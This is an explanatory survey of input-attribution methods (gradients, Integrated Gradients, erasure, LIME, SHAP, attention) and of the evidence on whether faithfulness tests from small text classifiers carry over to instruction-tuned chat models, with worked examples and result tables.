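# Whether attribution methods validated on small classifiers transfer to instruction-tuned language models

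## What is an attribution method, and how does a chat model differ from a classifier?

An attribution method scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it contributed to one particular output. When the input is text, the parts are words or pieces of words, and researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the sentence. A score is positive if the word raised the output and negative if the word lowered it. Many papers call this feature attribution or saliency, though input attribution is a plainer name.

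People use attribution methods mostly to catch models that get the right answer for a bad reason. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

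Training-data attribution scores a model's training examples, rather than the words in its input, by how much each contributed to a given output. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates how that output would change if one example had been given more or less weight in training.

Researchers have developed and tested input-attribution methods mostly on models like the newsgroup sorter, which output only one label. Zhao and Shan (2024) noted this in *ReAGent* and added that nobody knew whether the scores were accurate for models that write text, which are the models most people now use.

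### Tokens, logits and answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. After many layers of arithmetic, the model produces a logit, or raw score, for each option. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. With two options and logits of 2 and 0, the first option gets $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of this probability, here about −0.13. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the option.

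A classifier chooses among labels. A sentiment classifier, for example, has two labels, positive and negative, and produces a logit for each in a single run of the network. To make a fine-tuned classifier, developers take a general-purpose model such as Google's BERT (2018) and train it further on labelled examples of one task.

For a chat model the options are all the tokens in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them or more, and the choice happens over and over. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of an answer $y$ with $M$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is a product with one factor per token:

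$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(y_m \mid x, y_{<m})$$

The term $y_{<m}$ is the generated prefix, the text the model has already written by that point. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02.

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Developers then use instruction tuning to make it follow requests. They train it further on many kinds of requests paired with good answers, and often also on ratings of its own answers. Everyday chat assistants are instruction-tuned models.

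Every attribution needs a target, a single number to explain, because "Why did the model output this?" is too vague to compute. For a classifier, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of the label in question. For a language model, the target might be the log-probability of the next token or the difference between two tokens' scores. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses such a difference, so its attribution scores measure what made the model output one token rather than a particular alternative.

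### How the methods compute a score

Write $f(x)$ for the target, $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ in an input of $N$ tokens, and $s_i$ for that token's score.

The cheapest methods rely on the gradient, the rate at which the target changes when the embedding changes slightly. Gradient norm takes the size of that gradient:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

It has no sign, so it cannot separate a word that raised the target from one that lowered it. Gradient times input restores the sign by taking the dot product with the embedding itself:

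$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the idea to linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction. In a deep network, the gradient replaces the coefficient, but it describes the function only near the input. They give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

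Integrated Gradients is their repair. It starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, and adds up gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores then satisfy completeness, meaning they sum to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They acknowledge that this corresponds to no valid text, but argue that it is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps approximates the integral. They found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate it within 5% on most networks, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation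 system. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used five steps for their language models.

Erasure needs no gradients. It removes a token, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\neg i})$$

Here $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. One can remove the token by deleting it, replacing it with a mask symbol or another word, zeroing its embedding, or blocking the model's attention to it. The method chosen is called the replacement operator, and different operators can give different scores.

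Linear surrogates remove many tokens at once, in many random combinations, and fit a simple model to the results. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues applied to the newsgroup posts, codes each perturbed text as a list $z$ of ones and zeros for words present and absent, and then finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z\big)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to texts close to the original, and $\Omega$ limits the explanation to a fixed number of words. The fitted weights are the attribution scores.

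KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, runs the same kind of regression with a different weighting and without the penalty:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|z|}\,|z|\,(N-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of words present. The weight becomes infinite for the empty text and the full text, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both ends. With this weighting the regression yields Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Put the words into the text one at a time, note how much the target moves when word $i$ arrives, and average that over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only this division meets two further conditions. A feature absent from the input gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes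 so that the feature contributes more.

Attention-based scores read off quantities that the model computes anyway. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, build each position's representation as a weighted mix of information from other positions, and the weights are called attention. They do this in $L$ layers, each with $H$ parallel heads. The simplest score for token $i$, when the model predicts from position $t$, is an average:

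$$s_i = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)}_{t,i}$$

Other versions use only the last layer's weights, or multiply the weights through the layers to follow the flow from the original tokens, a method called attention rollout. None of them uses the target. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that attention is only one of the routes by which a token can affect an output. In their example, an older recurrent network, information also travels through memory cells.

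### A worked example

Take the review "funny, moving, overlong". Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 when the corresponding word is present and 0 when it is gone, and let the logit for "positive" be

$$f = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$$

The full review scores 3. Deleting "funny" lowers the score to 1, so erasure assigns it 2. "Moving" gets 2 by the same calculation. Deleting "overlong" raises the score to 4, so that word gets −1. For gradient times input, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is its coefficient, 2, and the input value is 1, so "funny" again gets 2. The other two words get 2 and −1. Both methods give the same score for every word, and the scores sum to 3. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, measured from the empty review, give the same numbers.

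Now suppose that praise saturates, and two compliments count for less than twice one:

$$f = \min(3,\ 2x_1 + 2x_2) - x_3$$

The two words interact because "funny" adds 2 points alone but only 1 when "moving" is already there. The review now scores 2, and the methods give different attributions.

| Method | funny | moving | overlong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
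| Erasure | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients (baseline: empty review) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |

The two compliments add up to 4, past the cap of 3, so a slight change in either has no effect and the gradient is zero. Erasure removes one compliment entirely, which lowers the score by 1. Integrated Gradients gives each compliment 1.5, because the slope is 2 for the first three quarters of the path and zero once the score reaches the cap. The Shapley value is also 1.5, the average of the 2 points a compliment adds when it comes first and the 1 point it adds when it comes second.

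All of these rows are correct, but they measure different things. Gradient times input measures the effect of a small change to the input, erasure measures the effect of deleting one word, and the other two methods divide the total among the words. A gradient-times-input score of 0 for "funny" therefore doesn't show that the word didn't matter, because deleting it could still change the output.

Erasure and gradient times input can agree even when words interact. Sarpong and Commey work through $f = x_1 x_2$ with both words present. Both methods give each word a credit of 1, because the function is linear in each word when the other is fixed, so the credits sum to 2 although the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with an empty baseline gives each word a half. If the baseline already contains the first word, the second word gets all the credit, even though the model and the prediction are unchanged.

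### Faithful and plausible

A heat-map can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation of the prediction.

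An explanation can improve people's decisions without having any connection to what the model computed, so its usefulness to them doesn't validate it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve.

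They conclude that faithfulness should be measured without human judgement or human annotations of which words ought to matter. This seems right to me, because a model may well have used the wrong words, and an accurate attribution would then look bad to an annotator.

Making explanations convincing has its own uses, but *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was correct.

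Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against calling a method simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Heat-maps are especially limited because they assume that parts of the input contribute independently, which "funny" and "moving" in the capped example do not.

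Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they usually test it by removing the high-scoring words and measuring how much the output changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models, so validation remains an open problem.

### What differs between the two settings

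A classifier has a fixed set of labels, each with one meaning. A chat model can express the same judgement in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability of the judgement. In *Usable XAI*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the example of a favourable film review, which a model might sum up as "it is a strong positive movie review" or by saying that the reviewer loves the film.

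Explaining a chat model's answer also takes more scores than explaining a classifier's prediction, which needs one per input token. For generated text, Zhao and Shan compute a separate set of scores for each answer token, so a 40-token prompt with a 200-token answer yields 8,000 scores for the prompt alone. Earlier answer tokens add more because they become part of the input. When the model generates the fiftieth token, its input includes the previous 49.

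The computation these methods need grows at different rates as the text gets longer. Wu and colleagues count about one model run per prompt word for erasure, and one forward run and one gradient computation per answer word for gradient times input. Integrated Gradients multiplies both of those by its number of steps. Exact Shapley values require running the model on every combination of words, which is more than 34 billion runs for 35 tokens, so KernelSHAP uses a sample of the combinations. Zhao and Shan's test prompts averaged 35 to 50 tokens, and their models had between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

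The same underlying model can be used with or without training on the task. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They fine-tuned one on labelled film reviews and news stories. The other was the off-the-shelf instruction-tuned version, which had to label the same texts without that training.

| | Fine-tuned classifier | Instruction-tuned chat model |
|---|---|---|
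| Length of output | One label | One token to several thousand |
| Choice of target | The label's logit or probability | One token's log-probability, a contrast between two tokens, or the log-probability of the whole answer |
| Generated prefix | None | Everything written so far, as input to the next token |
| Length of prompt | Typically a sentence to a few paragraphs | One line to whole documents and long conversations |
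| Model size | Often a few hundred million parameters or fewer | Roughly a billion parameters to hundreds of billions or more |
| Trained on the task | Yes, on labelled examples | Often not specifically; the prompt describes the task |

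## What was shown when attribution methods were tested on classifiers?

Researchers test an attribution method by removing the high-scoring words and measuring the change in the output, by retraining the model on data without the high-scoring parts, or by planting a word that decides the label and checking whether the method finds it. The main results date from 2018 to 2021 and come from image networks and from text classifiers about the size of BERT or smaller.

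### Removing the important words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathers seven datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each label. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against source texts and deciding whether a clinical trial found an effect. Average input length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens across the datasets. Both the passages people marked and those an attribution method picks out are called rationales.

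Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted label $j$ on input $x$, $r$ for the rationale, and $x \setminus r$ for the input with the rationale removed. The two measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing everything the model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency, despite the name, should be low, because keeping only the rationale should barely change the model's confidence.

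The capped logit for the earlier review, "funny, moving, overlong", is $\min(3,\ 2x_1 + 2x_2) - x_3$. The full review has a logit of 2, so the probability of "positive" is 0.88.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with nothing else | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| funny, moving | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.95 | −0.07 |
| overlong | 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

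"Funny" is a perfectly sufficient rationale but not a comprehensive one, because "moving" largely makes up for its removal. Adding "moving" makes the rationale comprehensive, but sufficiency then turns negative because the classifier scores the two words, without "overlong", as more positive than the whole review.

An attribution method scores each token but doesn't determine how many tokens count as the rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the changes. They compared three methods with a random ordering of the tokens, using a BERT-based classifier for the five datasets with shorter texts. The table shows their results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

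| Ordering of tokens | Films, comprehensiveness | Films, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on all five BERT datasets. The other two methods beat the random ordering by less, and attention had worse sufficiency than random on e-SNLI.

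The clinical-trial data show that a method can score far better than a random ordering on plausibility but no better on faithfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, attention weights matched the human-marked passages at 0.506, against 0.014 for a random ordering. On comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, attention weights scored −0.002 and the random ordering scored −0.001. However, the classifier for that task was weak, and DeYoung and colleagues noticed that weak models tend to show only marginal differences between orderings.

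They said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question and offered their two metrics as a starting point. Researchers have since adapted both metrics to generated text.

### Retraining after the removal

A review with its key words removed is unlike the reviews the classifier was trained on. The classifier's confidence may drop because the evidence is gone or because the input is unusual.

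Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy an image classifier loses because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Their classifier, ResNet-50, correctly labelled 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original drop came from showing the network a kind of image it had never seen.

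Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", builds the retraining in:

1. Train a network, and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
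4. Compare the result with random removal of the same share of pixels.

Removing the pixels that a good attribution method ranks highest should lower a network's accuracy more than removing the same number at random, because the network needs those pixels. For most of the methods tested, it lowered accuracy less. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, accuracy was 84.54% before any pixels were removed. Removing a random 90% of pixels lowered it to 68.37%. Removing the 90% ranked highest by Integrated Gradients lowered it only to 80.87%, and the plain gradient's top 90% lowered it to 78.36%, so both methods were worse than chance at finding the pixels that mattered.

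Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared adds random noise to the image 15 times, squares the resulting scores and averages them. Applied to the gradient, it brought Food-101 accuracy down to 8.34%, compared with 83.14% for the same averaging without squaring. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy scores, performed about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement. Squaring a single estimate without averaging helped only slightly.

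They also checked the test itself on artificial data with 16 features, four of which were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking seem reasonable. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

One problem with retraining is that the network being tested is not the one whose predictions the method explained. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That inference is reasonable, but the lack of a drop is much weaker evidence that the original model didn't use those inputs, since the retrained network can learn to use duplicates of a feature the original used. They acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every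 copy is removed, so they test several removal levels.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, since a blanked-out region in the shape of a bird still indicates a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, which would mean that a method's score depends partly on how blurry its heat-maps are.

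Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Doing the same with a model that has billions of parameters would hardly be practical.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues kept the existing classifier and compared each method with a random ordering of the words. This comparison accounts for the average damage done by removing words, but a method that favours words whose removal breaks the grammar still gets credit for the extra damage. The same problem arises when an instruction-tuned model does the classifying.

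### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can check attributions directly if they know in advance which words a classifier uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made this possible by teaching the classifier a shortcut, a simple rule for predicting the label.

The tests used three datasets: SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Each dataset was extended by about 20% with synthetic examples containing invented tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, the token "#0" indicated the first label and "#1" the second. In a harder version, a token counted only if another special token was also present. In the ordered-pair version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label.

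The classifiers were then tested on examples that all contained a shortcut, to verify that they had learned the rule. Those trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the chance level. So the shortcut was necessary for success on these examples, and the classifiers trained on the mixed data used it.

The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of the attribution ranking. For a one-token shortcut only the first place counts, and for a pair the first two. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older network that reads a text one word at a time. These are the results for SST-2:

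| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbed texts | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

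Gradient times input always found the one-token shortcut in the LSTM but missed it about 70% of the time in BERT. The gradient norm, which some researchers had dismissed because it has no sign, was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's ordered pairs. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged.

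Small choices in configuration mattered as much as the choice of method. Integrated Gradients did no better on BERT than gradient times input when the baseline was all-zero embeddings, which Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended for text. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped. Averaging the components of the gradient vector instead of taking its norm (its length) cut precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.41.

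The replacement operator affected LIME in the same way. On SST-2, when a token mattered only if another was also present, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.88 if the perturbed texts used the "unknown word" token and 0.62 if they used BERT's mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the fine-tuning data contained unknown-word tokens but no mask tokens. The unnatural-input problem therefore also arises within the attribution method.

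Unlike removal tests, this test has known correct answers, but only for rules that someone thought to plant. The planted rules concerned particular words in English texts with two possible labels, and each result comes from a single training run. A method that finds "#0" may still miss a subtler dependence, such as one on syntax or on overlap between two sentences.

### Rankings that change with the classifier

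Most of these experiments varied the attribution method and kept the rest of the setup fairly constant. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) also varied the model and the task in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (a CNN, which scans short runs of words) on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweet sentiment.

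Each method was scored on five properties. Faithfulness was measured by masking tokens in steps of 10%, from 10% to 100%, starting with the highest-scored, and adding up the loss in the classifier's performance. The other four properties were how well the scores agree with words marked by humans, how well they predict the model's confidence, whether models with similar internal activity get similar attributions, and whether similar inputs get similar attributions. The table shows the highest-scoring method in each setting and its average over the five properties, on a scale from 0 to 1.

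| Classifier | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME (0.809) | Gradient norm (0.687) | Gradient times input, norm (0.754) |
| CNN | Gradient times input, norm (0.881) | Gradient norm (0.796) | LIME (0.681) |
| LSTM | Gradient times input, norm (0.820) | Gradient times input, norm (0.685) | Guided Backpropagation, norm (0.720) |

Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. "Norm" means that the method multiplies the gradient by the embedding, component by component, and takes the length of the result. For Guided Backpropagation, it means taking the length of the modified gradient instead.

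Gradient methods came first or second in every setting, and Atanasova and colleagues recommend them. But no single method was always best, and some scored worse than random in particular settings. On film reviews, LIME averaged 0.233 for the LSTM, compared with 0.343 for random scores, and erasure averaged 0.323 for BERT, compared with 0.517 for random scores. The averages should also be treated with some caution as evidence of faithfulness, because one of their five components is agreement with human annotators, which Jacovi and Goldberg had argued should play no part in judging faithfulness.

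The studies partly contradict each other. On e-SNLI with a BERT classifier, DeYoung and colleagues found LIME more faithful than the gradient, whereas Atanasova and colleagues found gradient methods the most faithful. The two studies removed tokens in different ways and summarized the effect on the classifier differently.

The evidence on gradient times input is just as mixed. In one configuration, Atanasova and colleagues averaged its components, which ranks tokens in the same order as the dot product that Bastings and colleagues used. Both groups found that this version performed poorly on BERT. On LSTMs, Bastings and colleagues found it excellent at locating planted tokens, but it was among the weakest methods in Atanasova and colleagues' diagnostic comparison.

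Methods also disagree about which words matter in a single sentence. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from both gradient times input and LIME, and a middle score from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier is biased about named actors could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

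One explanation is that the methods measure different things, as the capped review showed, so their results need not agree. But this doesn't help the developer choose a heat-map. Bastings and colleagues recommend that developers plant a shortcut of the suspected type in their own data and model, then use whichever method finds it. For BERT and simple token combinations, they recommend the gradient norm.

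These studies therefore provide fairly modest evidence for transfer. Several methods beat random scores on several classifiers, sometimes by a lot. But their ranking changed between an LSTM and BERT trained on the same sentences, so there is little reason to expect a ranking found on BERT to hold for a chat model.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP, can do no better than guessing on some common questions.

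The theorem concerns how a model's output behaves when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value and the others stay put. It has these conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
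- The baseline gives some weight to values of the feature outside the $\delta$ range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour one might specify inside the range, it contains every model that behaves that way there and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere.

Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the last condition. Now pick any two behaviours, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls", and any rule that chooses between them by looking only at the attribution. Let specificity be the probability that the rule correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability that it correctly recognises the second, each in the worst case over all models with that behaviour. Then

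$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, which meets this bound exactly. No rule based on the attribution can beat it.

Two models with a single feature show why. Let the feature's baseline be 0 and its current value 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B is $f(x) = 3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $f(x) = 2 - x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The score reflects the change in output between the baseline and the input, while the question was about the model's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

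One application is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, such as income, to get a better decision. The other is detecting spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the output responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the worst case over all models can come up in practice. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under a mild condition on the baseline, the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried both applications on real examples. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad could do better on tabular data, but on images every method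 performed close to guessing.

The result does not apply to linear models or to the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline. For small enough changes, the gradient detects perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and running the model each time, which measures the feature's effect directly.

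In text, deleting a word usually moves it all the way to the baseline, outside the range that the theorem covers, so the theorem doesn't establish whether Shapley values predict the effect of deleting a word. The two can differ, as in the capped review, where "funny" has a Shapley value of 1.5 but deleting it lowers the score by 1.

### Small classifiers in 2026

Researchers still validate attribution methods this way. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used SST-2, the same film-review sentences as Bastings and colleagues, and GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters and no instruction tuning. They scored features inside the model rather than words. They got 32,768 features at the model's seventh layer from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's internal activity as a long list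 of mostly inactive features.

They trained two small sentiment classifiers, called probes, on those features to get a single number for the attribution methods to explain. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer, and each classified about three quarters of the sentences correctly. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input then scored each feature by its contribution to the probe's output.

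Xie and Al-Moubayed changed each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded the shift in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared these shifts with the attribution scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

On the probe with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but much less with the measured effects. SHAP's ranking of features by the size of their effect correlated with the measured sizes at 0.279. For direction (whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful"), the correlation was −0.157, which was not significantly different from zero. The linear probe's weights alone did better than SHAP on direction, at 0.410 against −0.054. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that any of them is faithful. Finding methods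 that agree would therefore not solve the disagreement problem.

However, the low correlations may not be due to errors in SHAP, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately because people want to understand the language model, but even a perfectly accurate explanation of the probe would fail the test if the probe and GPT-2 used the features differently.

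They also ran a test in which part of the correct answer was known. In 100 pairs of sentences, they either added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word, then checked whether the attribution scores identified the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs, so deleting the word usually affected the model's output even though SHAP did little better than chance at identifying the changed features. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion makes small changes to many features, each too slight to detect.

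## Do the same methods work when an instruction-tuned model does the classifying?

A chat model differs from a small classifier in several ways, including the length of its answers. Researchers can remove that difference by asking the chat model for only a label. *Learning to Explain* (2025), for example, uses prompts that tell language models to answer only "A" for a positive review and "B" for a negative one. The attribution method then explains one token's score, much as it explains one class's score for a classifier. If attribution methods still do worse on the chat model, long answers can't be the reason.

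### The same texts, two versions of one model

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh made the most direct comparison, using the fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2b described earlier. The texts came from SST-2, IMDB and AG-News (news stories in four categories), and the fine-tuned version was trained separately on each dataset.

Their attributions are contrastive. For each text, the target label $t$ is the one with the highest logit and the foil $f$ is the runner-up. A token's score is its contribution to the target minus its contribution to the foil:

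$$s_i = s_i^{t} - s_i^{f}$$

If "dull" adds 2 to the logit for "negative" and takes 1 from the logit for "positive", its contrastive score is 3.

To test the scores, they trained a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the high-scoring words fluently instead of deleting them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Mask between 5% and 50% of the tokens in each training text at random, and train the editor to restore the original from the masked text and its label.
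2. Take a new text, mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and give the editor the masked text with the foil label.
3. Let the editor fill the gaps, and run the classifying model on the result.
4. If the label hasn't flipped to the foil, mask another 10% and try again, stopping at 50%.

A good attribution method should need little masking to flip the label, because the editor rewrites the words that the label depended on. The table shows the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over 200 texts per dataset, with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, as the editor. A text whose label never flips counts as 50%.

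| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruct | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruct | AG-News, fine-tuned | AG-News, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
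| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

On SST-2, the gradient norm beat random order by 11.1 points on the fine-tuned model but by only 3.4 points on the instruct model. On IMDB its advantage fell from 14.7 points to 3.3.

These averages understate the effect because of the 50% cap. On SST-2, masking tokens in gradient-norm order flipped the fine-tuned model's label in 67.5% of the texts, against 22.5% for random order. On the instruct model, the figures were 34.5% and 21.0%. The flip rates and averages together imply that the texts that flipped needed about a quarter of their tokens masked in all four cases. So the gap between the gradient norm and random order comes almost entirely from how many texts flipped.

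AG-News is much weaker evidence that the type of model matters. With this editor, no method beat random order on the instruct model, and even on the fine-tuned model, the best method beat it by only 2 points. The editor rarely flipped an AG-News label for either model, perhaps because it is hard to turn a sports story into a business story by changing half of its words.

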